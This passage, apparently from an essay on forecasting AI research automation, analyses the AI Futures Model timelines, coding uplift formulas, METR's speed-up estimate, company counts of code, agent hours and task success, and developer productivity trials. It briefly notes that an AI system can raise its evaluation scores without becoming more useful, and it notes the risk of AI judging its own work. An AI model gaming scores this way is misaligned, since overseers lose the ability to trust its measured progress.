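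This version starts at the moment of full automation, as if AI had contributed nothing before. Davidson and Houlden note that if earlier systems had already made research ten times as fast, those systems would have found many of the easy improvements, leaving less for full automation to achieve. They therefore also simulated a gradual boost, in which AI first adds 10% to the pace of software progress and its contribution grows to the full amount over five years.

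| AI progress compressed into one year | Sudden automation | Gradual automation |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 56% | 59% |
| At least 10 years | 17% | 32% |

The more extreme outcome is nearly twice as likely with gradual automation, although the worry about easy improvements would suggest the opposite. But Davidson and Houlden changed two other inputs at the same time. Because the simulation starts earlier, with less advanced software, they raised the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and moved the limits three orders of magnitude further away. They suspect these changes caused the difference. The changes make sense, but they make it impossible to isolate the effect of gradual automation from this comparison.

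The gradual version also raises AI's contribution on a fixed schedule tied to the growth of computing power, so better AI doesn't bring full automation any closer in the model. Forecasting when full automation will arrive requires a model in which the automated share depends on what AI can do.

### Coding on a curve, research taste apart

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) divides AI research into coding, which includes implementing experiments, and research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results. It forecasts when two milestones on the way to full automation will be reached. The first is an Automated Coder, with which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. The second is a Superhuman AI Researcher, with which the company would prefer AI researchers alone to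 a team of the best human researchers without AI.

The automated share of coding follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as AI becomes more capable. If the curve levelled off at exactly 100%, it would never reach full automation, and people would always do some coding better than AI. The forecasters consider this unrealistic, so they let the curve level off above 100% and cap the share at 100%.

The level at which forecasters assume the automation curve would flatten determines how hard the last tasks are to automate. If the curve would level off at 105%, going from 90% to 100% takes about two thirds as much additional capability as going from 50% to 90%. If it would level off at 101%, that same final step takes about 1.2 times as much as going from 50% to 90%. Both levels are invented for illustration. Two forecasters could agree on everything they had observed up to an automated share of 90%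 and still expect the Automated Coder at quite different times.

In this model, AI's research taste is measured as a level comparable with that of human researchers, not as an automated share. Better taste yields more progress from each experiment. Taste matters most after the Automated Coder arrives, when experiment compute is the bottleneck and further progress comes increasingly from running better experiments.

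### Three to five years later, then back again

The forecasters' earlier model, used for *AI 2027*, gave a median of 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder. The December 2025 model gave 2032. The AI Futures Project attributes most of this shift of three to five years to better modelling of automation, especially smaller speed-ups before coding is fully automated. New evidence about AI mattered less, so the date would have moved by years even if their opinion of present-day models had not changed.

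For his final forecast, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, added about a year and a half to the model's median to account for mistakes he might not know about and a possible shortage of training data. Only some of the model's inputs come from data, and the others are intuitive guesses.

By April 2026 the dates had moved part of the way back. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The present automated share played only a minor part in this change. At the time, the model used METR's time horizon to set how capable an Automated Coder had to be, and Kokotajlo and Lifland now thought that the horizon doubled every 4 or 4.5 months instead of every 5.5.

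Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Reaching this lower requirement for full automation takes about 1.6 fewer doublings, which brought the date forward by about six months at four months per doubling.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) acknowledges that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. It adds two other ways to set the required capability. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the authors prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, but the value an Automated Coder would need is clearer. The new methods changed the forecast dates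 only slightly.

### How today's uplift becomes a date

The August update includes a simple version of the uplift method, with three inputs. The quantity that grows is the gain from AI, or uplift minus one, since an uplift of one means that AI makes no difference. If the gain doubles at a constant rate, then

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

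Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the gain (uplift minus 1). The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The next table varies the present uplift and the doubling time. Its second column uses Amdahl's law to convert the uplift into the automated share of coding, assuming AI does its part instantly and for free.

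| Present uplift | Automated share of coding | Months if gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 23 | 33 | 46 |
| 2 | 50% | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| 4 | 75% | 9 | 13 | 19 |

With a doubling time of five months, raising the assumed share from 17% to 75% brings the date forward from May 2029 to September 2027. That is a modest change, given how different companies with those two shares would be. Because the growth is exponential, halving the present gain delays the date by one doubling time, whatever the gain's size. Even Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for the uplift, 1.04, puts the date 44 months away.

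An error in the doubling time changes the forecast more when more doublings remain. Raising the doubling time from 3.5 to 7 months adds 23 months to the forecast if the present uplift is 1.2, but only 9 months if it is 4. The required uplift matters least. Using the full model's value of 32 instead of 20 adds only 3.5 months at a doubling time of 5 months.

The growth rate comes from weak evidence. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain (uplift minus 1) therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the later figure was for Claude Mythos Preview, whose capabilities were above the company's long-term trend. Correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised it to five months, partly because other researchers he respects, including Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, had the impression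 that uplift was growing more slowly.

The staff may well overestimate how much AI helps them. If they overstate the gain threefold in every survey, the error cancels out of the doubling time, but the estimate of the present level is too high. Correcting it adds about eight months to the forecast if the doubling time is five months. If their overstatement has grown with each new model, the doubling time is wrong too, and the delay could be much longer.

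The full model fits the logistic curve for coding to the current uplift and its growth rate, then calculates when the curve reaches 100%. It also includes changes in the supply of researchers and computing power, and feedback from AI's own research. Uplift grows roughly exponentially at first, but faster near full automation. The simple formula is therefore a good guide to what the date depends on, but it describes growth near full automation less well.

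Kokotajlo was struck that his estimates based on time horizons, revenue and uplift gave almost the same date for the Automated Coder. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three. He and his colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they acknowledge they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

### The surprise of November 2026

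Less than three months later, METR reported the doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress that Cotra started from, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from this that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of theirs, had given a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November less than a 4% chance. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

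In Greenblatt's formula, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires research labour to be about 3.7 times as fast. If AI labour is free and unlimited, reaching that speed requires an automated share of 73% at σ = 0 or 48% at σ = 0.5.

All the forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that one would arrive before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

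A higher present uplift explains only part of the change in dates. If coding were 3.7 times as fast in November, the three-input formula would bring the Automated Coder forward only from May 2028 to January 2028. Coding uplift is probably higher than the uplift for all research labour, but doubling the gain again would bring the date forward only another five months. The rest comes from faster growth and from better research taste than the forecasters had assumed.

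They checked the result with several methods:

| What the method uses | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, with a 1.7 times speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its tasks | Late 2027 |
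| A toy model by Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
| Exponential growth in staff-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

Only the method that uses Anthropic's automation levels directly extrapolates an automated share, by projecting forward the percentage of research tasks at each level. It doesn't allow for any acceleration from the automation itself, so its forecast date is conservative in that respect. But it also assumes that the remaining tasks will follow the same trend as those AI has already taken over, which would make the date too early if the last tasks are unusually hard.

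The forecasters got the earliest date by running their existing model many times with different inputs and keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. In the median remaining run, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September, and further automation raised it to the top of the human range within months.

The filter has a weakness because the very few runs that reached a speed-up of 1.7 so soon tended to accelerate very sharply just beforehand. If AI's contribution rises sharply in the autumn of a run, it usually keeps rising sharply in the winter. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, growth was slower and the Superhuman AI Researcher came later.

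Even with this requirement, the gain grows from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. So the February 2027 date comes from relying on a single estimate for November and ignoring what the forecasters believed about May. The later dates in the table deserve more weight, though the mid-2028 date depends on staff reports that may be too optimistic and assumes exponential growth that may be too slow.

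### How fast does research taste improve?

For the period after coding is automated, the forecast is especially sensitive to how much AI's research taste improves with each year of progress at the 2025 pace. The forecasters measure this improvement in standard deviations of taste among human researchers. Kokotajlo's estimate is 3. By August, Lifland had raised his from 2.1 to 2.3 after seeing preliminary results from an evaluation of research taste.

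About three standard deviations separate the median researcher from the best in a thousand. Suppose AI has the research taste of a median researcher today and progress runs at twice the 2025 pace. AI would then match the best researcher in about six months at Kokotajlo's rate, about eight months at Lifland's, and about three years at a rate of 0.5 standard deviations a year before doubling. These figures leave out any further acceleration, but they explain why the November dates are so early. In the model, an AI that starts with a median researcher's taste needs little improvement to match the best.

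The forecast depends more on taste than on the exact share of coding that AI does. Raising that share from 50% to 75% saves eight months in the August formula, but a different plausible assumption about taste could add years.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, tested this by splitting taste into two skills. "Transfer" is the ability to find small experiments whose results also hold in large ones. AI can practise it, because someone eventually runs the large experiment and sees whether the gain is still there. "Validity" is the ability to tell whether a better score on the large experiment means that the model is better at anything people care about. This is harder to learn, since it may take months of real use to find out, and a system can raise its scores without becoming more useful.

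In the variant, transfer improves by three standard deviations a year, as in the AI Futures Model, but validity improves by only 0.5. AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks then arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if both improve by three. The slower rate is an assumption, and nobody has measured it. Still, slowing one part of one skill delays the arrival by 20 months, which is more than most plausible errors in the present automated share would shift it.

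### Is 1.7 too high?

The forecasters published the November update quickly because they considered it urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted these would overturn the main conclusions. They also tried to work out why their August model had been so wrong, but found no firm answer. Until they find one, it is hard to know whether filtering the old model corrects its mistake.

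METR would not have been surprised by any total acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times, so the figure of 1.7 has a wide margin of error. Tadepalli had earlier endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he argues that the figure is too high because Anthropic may have increased its experiment compute faster than usual. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's formula, twice the usual experiment compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

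The argument is sensible, but it lowers the estimate less than one might expect. If overall progress has doubled and experiment compute is twice its usual level, the formula still gives a speed-up of about 1.55 from research labour. Compute would have to be far above trend to reduce AI's contribution to what forecasters expected in August. Anthropic hasn't published the figures needed to settle this.

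Tadepalli has a stronger objection to the labour uplift. He earlier showed that a sevenfold serial speed-up would be enough to explain most of the acceleration. He points out that a company with such an uplift should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its AI, and he doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree. On the same assumptions, a company with the uplift of 3.7 calculated above should still prefer losing up to 93% of its researchers or 80% of its compute.

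When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade for frontier coding agents, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a labour speed-up of only about 1.3, which would make overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. By his account, the question compared the agents with an older model, GPT-5.2, so the answers leave out whatever that model already contributed. OpenAI may also get less out of its AI than Anthropic does. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be higher than 1.3, but not by much.

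If he is right, the August forecasts were more accurate than the November ones, and much of the shift of one to three years should be undone. Mowshowitz takes a position in between, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. He notes that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the dates dramatically.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside two other companies, OpenAI and Google, show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts assume. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in the *AI 2027* scenario or in extrapolations of METR's time horizon. This is a serious problem for forecasts that rely on time horizons, but less of one for newer forecasts based on uplift, because AI can speed up engineers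 considerably without finishing long tasks alone.

Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind has returned to the frontier, though he and many others had assumed its internal models were weaker than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If AI uplift were already decisive, a company with weaker AI should have fallen further behind. But he concedes that its internal models may still be behind, in which case its public releases are weak evidence of who is accelerating.

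His remaining objection concerns the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that matches experts in every field, which the AI Futures Model treats as more of the same research. People who expect slower progress often dispute this step, because progress in AI research may not carry over to fields where good data are scarce. METR's evidence comes from AI research at one company and does not show how quickly such data would become available. Even a forecaster who accepts the figure of 1.7 and the earliest date for a Superhuman AI Researcher could therefore expect AI to take years longer to match experts in every field.

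## What do counts of code, agent hours and completed tasks show?

Forecasters have to rely mostly on what AI companies publish about themselves to estimate how much AI research AI does today. The companies can easily count the code their AI writes, the hours their agents run and the tasks those agents finish. Some of these counts help narrow down AI's share of baseline hours, the measure that converts into a speed, but none of them measures that share directly.

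### Code

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged at Anthropic before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and over 80% by May 2026. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years of little change. The company warns that the factor of eight is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity and not quality.

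The two figures are hard to reconcile. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would now merge 800. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of them, the other 160 would exceed the engineer's entire output two years earlier. That would be surprising at a company where one employee had not written any code for about five months. Anthropic says that its attribution system misses some of Claude's code, and that the remainder includes code generated by ordinary programs. If engineers now write half as many lines by hand as in 2024, the hand-written share is 50 of the 800 lines, or about 6%. So even if lines were a fair measure of coding work, the maximum speedup in coding could be anywhere from five to 16 times.

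Lines of code also differ in quality. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Some of the growth in lines during 2025 therefore came from poorer code, which somebody had to review and perhaps rewrite.

The best-known dispute over such figures is about a March 2025 prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Whether he was right depends on which code one counts. Anthropic's leaders reach 90% by including scripts and experimental code, but a post from Redwood Research judged the prediction by the code people commit to the relevant repositories. By a similar standard, Anthropic, which makes the tool, still put its own figure at only "more than 80%" eight months after the deadline.

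Redwood Research also argued in its post that the 90% figure, even if true, would mean less than it seems to. It guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate a lot of very low-value code with little effort. One reader found this surprising, since the post counted only committed code. Engineers presumably have some reason to want the code they commit, so less of it should be low-value.

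The guess is plausible even if little of the code is junk. By Amdahl's law, an engineer who spends half her time writing code can at most double her speed by automating it. Suppose AI writes 90 lines for every 10 of hers, but without AI she would have written only 20 of those 90. AI has then replaced two thirds of the coding she would have done anyway, and she works 1.5 times as fast. The argument is weaker for someone who spends more of their time coding. If coding takes up 70% of the job and AI actually replaces 90% of it, they work 2.7 times as fast.

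Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains a similar pair of statements. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026), the company wrote that Claude produces a "large majority" of merged production code and significantly speeds up internal research, but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This agrees only loosely with Redwood Research, whose estimate is about engineers rather than research as a whole. With Greenblatt's exponents, software progress slightly less than twice as fast is compatible with labour up to 3.5 times as fast. If AI had taken over 80% of the baseline hours at negligible cost, labour would be at least five times as fast, which exceeds that limit, so the share of code can't be read as a share of research.

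### Agent hours and spending

OpenAI defines an agent-workday as eight hours of continuous work by an agent. Until June 2026, its agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff. By mid-August they did 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and in October, as Infobae reported, they did 5.7 per researcher per calendar day. If researchers work five days a week, the October figure corresponds to about eight agent-workdays per human workday.

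eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly interprets the August figure as the amount of work that OpenAI hands to agents, not as the number of researchers they could replace. If these ratios were treated as automated shares, they would imply that AI did 76% of the work in August and 89% in October. By Amdahl's law, research labour would then be four times as fast in August and nine times as fast in October, which nobody at OpenAI has suggested.

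Two examples from Anthropic show how widely the value of an agent's hour varies. When a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude took about two hours to find the debugging setting responsible. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days, so each agent hour replaced 8 to 12 human hours. In the second example, agents spent 800 hours on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it, or perhaps 80 hours between them. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, and the researchers closed 23%. An agent hour may have been worth less than a human hour, or the agents may have reached a result that the researchers would not have reached in 800 hours.

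Token counts have the same weakness. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that output for the typical research employee rose 124-fold between December 2025 and August 2026. Nobody's research became 124 times as productive, so "output" must refer to what the agents write.

Tokens are also a poor guide to which parts of research AI does. OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by the phases in Epoch AI's task list. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in both January and August, although every category grew in between. Only a minimal fraction of tokens went to high-level planning, but this is weak evidence about who does the planning. A plan may take a page and the code to carry it out thousands of lines, so the fraction would be small even if AI did all the planning. OpenAI states plainly that people set research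 priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and this is better evidence that people still do the planning.

Spending is more useful to a forecaster, since the weight of AI in the feedback loop depends on its share of research spending. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. The October rate comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, so if a researcher costs $1 million a year, agents would account for 37% of the combined cost. AI's true share of research spending is probably much lower, because running its own models presumably costs OpenAI less than list price and because the total should also include experiment compute. On the other hand, a tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day, so average use is well above the median, which would raise the share. The growth in spending may matter more than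 its current level, because spending that quadruples in two months can soon make up a large part of any budget.

One of OpenAI's simplest figures may come closest to measuring automation in the sense of baseline hours, because it concerns work that people no longer do. Several teams used to hold office hours where colleagues could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. Agents seem to have taken over work that people used to do for one another. OpenAI doesn't convert these declines into hours, and answering colleagues' questions was probably a small part of anyone's week.

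### What a success rate leaves out

Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight hours. These figures come closer to measuring research than agent hours do, because they are based on results, but they depend heavily on which tasks are included.

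According to the September report, OpenAI used an agentic classifier, an AI agent that examines work sessions and decides whether the agent in each one succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcomes it could determine, and dropped any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the result substantially. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, 40 have uncertain outcomes, and agents succeed at 46% of the other 60. The published rate is 46%, but the rate for all 100 tasks could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. The uncertain cases are unlikely to be a random sample of the tasks. A crashed training run is an obvious failure, but it may take weeks to find out whether an analysis was right. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes assignments that looked complete but contained mistakes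 that took people a lot of work to fix. A classifier that misses such mistakes would count those assignments as successes.

Success also varies greatly between kinds of work. The next table combines figures from OpenAI and TechRadar with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published by the Russian news site iXBT. Some rows are single tasks and others are broad categories that may overlap with them.

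| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models | 25% |

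With differences this large, a change in the mix of tasks can raise the overall success rate even if the agents don't improve. If monitoring grows from a fifth of delegated tasks to three fifths, and the rest are inference code, the success rate rises from 36% to 57%. OpenAI's warning about this is worth taking seriously because the two uses it singled out for notable growth between January and August, besides code, were technical help and monitoring, which have the highest success rates in the table. The bias could also go the other way. Researchers increasingly delegate higher-level tasks, and if the added tasks are harder than others of the same length, the true improvement is larger than the published one.

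An experiment at Anthropic shows how much the choice of cases can affect a result. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher was about to go down a wrong path, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases. Anthropic then repeated the test with 127 moments in which the researcher had made a good choice, and the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. Neither figure applies to research as a whole, and neither would their average, because it would depend on the mix of cases Anthropic picked.

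Even a perfectly measured success rate doesn't determine the automated share of research. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours. Agents complete 46 of them alone, which saves 138 hours, but checking all 100 results takes half an hour each, or 50 hours. If a person has to do the other 54 tasks from scratch, the agents save 88 of the 300 hours, or 29%. If a person can instead fix the agents' work on each of those 54 tasks in an hour, the agents save 196 hours, or 65%. If delegated tasks make up half of all research work, the automated share is 15% in the first case and 33% in the second, and research labour becomes 1.2 or 1.5 times as fast.

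The second case may be closer to how people work at OpenAI. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI's definition of an "automated research intern" also includes human direction, which explains how it could announce that it had built one that could handle tasks lasting a few days, while its agents still failed most half-day tasks when left alone.

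Anthropic publishes a similar figure for Claude Code. The company counts a session as a success if a Claude judge decides that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The two companies' figures don't show whether Anthropic's agents are better than OpenAI's, because the companies sort tasks differently and use different judges, and their staff may delegate very different work.

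### Anthropic's scale from no AI to full autonomy

A company can avoid some of these problems by starting from all of its research work, including the parts that nobody delegates to AI. Anthropic tried this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). Its prototype "R&D Automation Index" uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. In Anthropic's terms, AI "collaborates" at level 3, where people direct it closely, and "leads" at level 4, where they only supervise it.

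Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at level 4 in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above. Nothing that Anthropic measured had reached level 5, at which AI would find a problem, work out a solution, and develop, test and deploy it.

One can estimate a rough speed from these levels by guessing how many of the original hours people still spend on work at each level. The next table assumes that the index weights tasks by baseline hours, and that 26% of the work is at level 4, 64% at level 3 and 10% below that.

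| Human hours still needed at level 4 | At level 3 | Below level 3 | Speed of research labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 90% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 50% | 100% | 2.1 |
| 10% | 25% | 100% | 3.5 |

The guesses are invented, but they cover a fairly wide range, and the resulting speeds are far below what one might expect if AI collaborates on or leads over 90% of the work. Most of the uncertainty comes from level 3, which covers nearly two thirds of the work. The speeds depend more on whether close direction takes up a quarter or 70% of the hours the work used to take than on whether 26% or 36% of the work has reached level 4.

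The trend is probably steeper than the underlying change. A task counts towards the 26% once AI can do most of it from a general request, so a slightly better model could move many tasks to level 4 at once, even if the hours people spend on them fell only a little. The AI Futures Project extended this trend for one of its November forecasts, and such jumps could make the extrapolation too high or too low.

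Anthropic derived the levels from internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. These records probably capture discussions about code and experiments better than they capture time spent thinking about what to try next. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's own work is risky. Even so, the index is the best published figure for forecasters, because its denominator is research work as a whole. It would be much more useful if Anthropic published the human hours that remain at each level.

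### Who has the ideas?

Deciding what to try takes little time, so an index weighted by hours can be high while people still make the most important decisions. To examine this, OpenAI asked its researchers where the core ideas behind two recent models had come from.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas, although models helped to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for either model.

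By this measure, AI's share is close to zero, even though the company's agents work several times as many hours as its staff. But the measure is biased, because researchers named the ideas they remembered as central, which excludes hundreds of small choices about settings, data and bug fixes, and they may have been inclined to credit themselves. Credit also can't be divided into shares in a case like the second pretraining researcher's, where an idea fails until someone suggests a modification, because both contributions are necessary.

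Anthropic argues that the small choices matter more. In its account, breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, counting core ideas greatly understates AI's contribution. Anthropic pictures people spending most of their time setting directions, a single-digit percentage of the work, while Claude handles the rest. That would imply labour more than ten times as fast if directing and checking Claude took no extra time. But the company said in August that research was not yet twice as fast, which suggests that this picture describes where Anthropic is heading better than how it works now.

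### Low apples and high apples

Even if a company recorded whether a person or an agent found each improvement to its models, the share found by agents could greatly exceed their contribution to progress. Cunningham and Shetty explain this with an "apple-picking" model, in which improvements are apples at different heights on a tree and agents pick the low ones first.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher has 100 equally valuable improvements to find. Without AI, the 80 easy ones would take her a day each and the 20 hard ones 20 days each. Working 20 days a month and starting with the easy ones, she finds 20 improvements a month for the first four months and one a month after that.

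Now she gets agents that find all 80 easy improvements immediately but none of the hard ones. She starts on the hard ones at once.

| Improvements found by the end of | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 20 | 81 |
| Month 2 | 40 | 82 |
| Month 4 | 80 | 84 |
| Month 12 | 88 | 92 |

After four months, agents have found 80 of the 84 improvements, or 95%. Without them she would have had 80 by then, so they have added only four, and the lead never grows beyond that. The agents saved her 80 of the 480 days the whole tree would have taken, which is 17% of the baseline hours and a speed-up of 1.2 times. An observer who measured only the first month would have concluded that AI had made research four times as fast.

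Anthropic's optimisation test hides how improvements get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, because every new model starts from the same code. The company gives each model code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In real research, earlier models and people have already made the easy improvements. Anthropic itself cautions that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training. The test is good evidence that newer models are better at optimising code, but not that they would achieve similar speed-ups on code that experts have already optimised.

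The example is too pessimistic if agents get better or new easy improvements appear. A better model might make half of the hard improvements, which would save 200 of the remaining 400 days, far more than the first agents saved. A discovery such as a new training method also creates new easy improvements, which agents could make within days instead of months. Some easy improvements are also ones that people would never have made, such as Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic. AI's contribution would last in all these cases, but a count of improvements can't distinguish them from the case in which agents only make improvements sooner than people would have. To tell the difference, a company would need to estimate when, if ever, its researchers would have made each improvement without AI.

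## How well can researchers judge how much AI speeds them up?

Researchers who worked on a project can tell which code mattered and have some idea how long it would have taken by hand, information that counts of code and tasks leave out. AI companies therefore ask their staff how much AI speeds them up, and forecasters use the answers. But to answer, people have to compare their actual week with a hypothetical week without AI. METR knew of only one study that had checked such answers against measured times for the same people, and those people were wrong about whether AI sped them up at all (METR, 2026).

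### The 2025 trial

Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) describes a randomised trial for which METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects in early 2025. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large projects into pieces of an hour or two. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Because the developers made their estimates before the assignment, METR could use them as a fair baseline for both groups of tasks.

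The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, according to the forum comment *I think there is nuance about the downlift study*. Afterward, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when it had made them 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5.

In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant describes opening social media while a prompt was running and staying there much longer than the prompt took, though less so during the trial. People can easily leave such time out of their estimates and so miss a slowdown. Most participants had less than 50 hours of practice with the tools, so the trial can't show how well people judge AI's effect on their speed after a year of daily use.

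The slowdown result is out of date because the developers used models from the generation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly as assistants, before agents that carry out whole tasks became common. The gap between how much they believed AI changed their speed and what METR measured is still relevant, because nobody has measured it again.

### Why the later trial is hard to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, making them 1.2 times as fast, and the new developers took 4% less, making them 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

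METR believes the true speed-up is larger, because the trial lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI.

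A modest amount of such selection could hide a large speed-up. Suppose developers held back tasks worth 20% of their baseline hours, and AI does those tasks ten times as fast. If AI cuts the time for everything else by 4%, developers are really 1.27 times as fast overall. If the held-back tasks were worth 40% of the hours, they are 1.6 times as fast. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a raw speed-up of 6% across all developers, and about 20% under deliberately high assumptions that allow for selection.

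METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed developers up, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. Many developers now work on something else while an agent runs, so they can't say how long any one task took. The problem is probably worse at AI companies. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times, and over a tenth ran at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Surveys have covered the tools that matter most to forecasts, but no trial has tested them.

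### From 1.25 to 12 at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff have reported rapidly growing uplift:

| Survey | Respondents | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Around August 2025 | Staff | About 1.25 |
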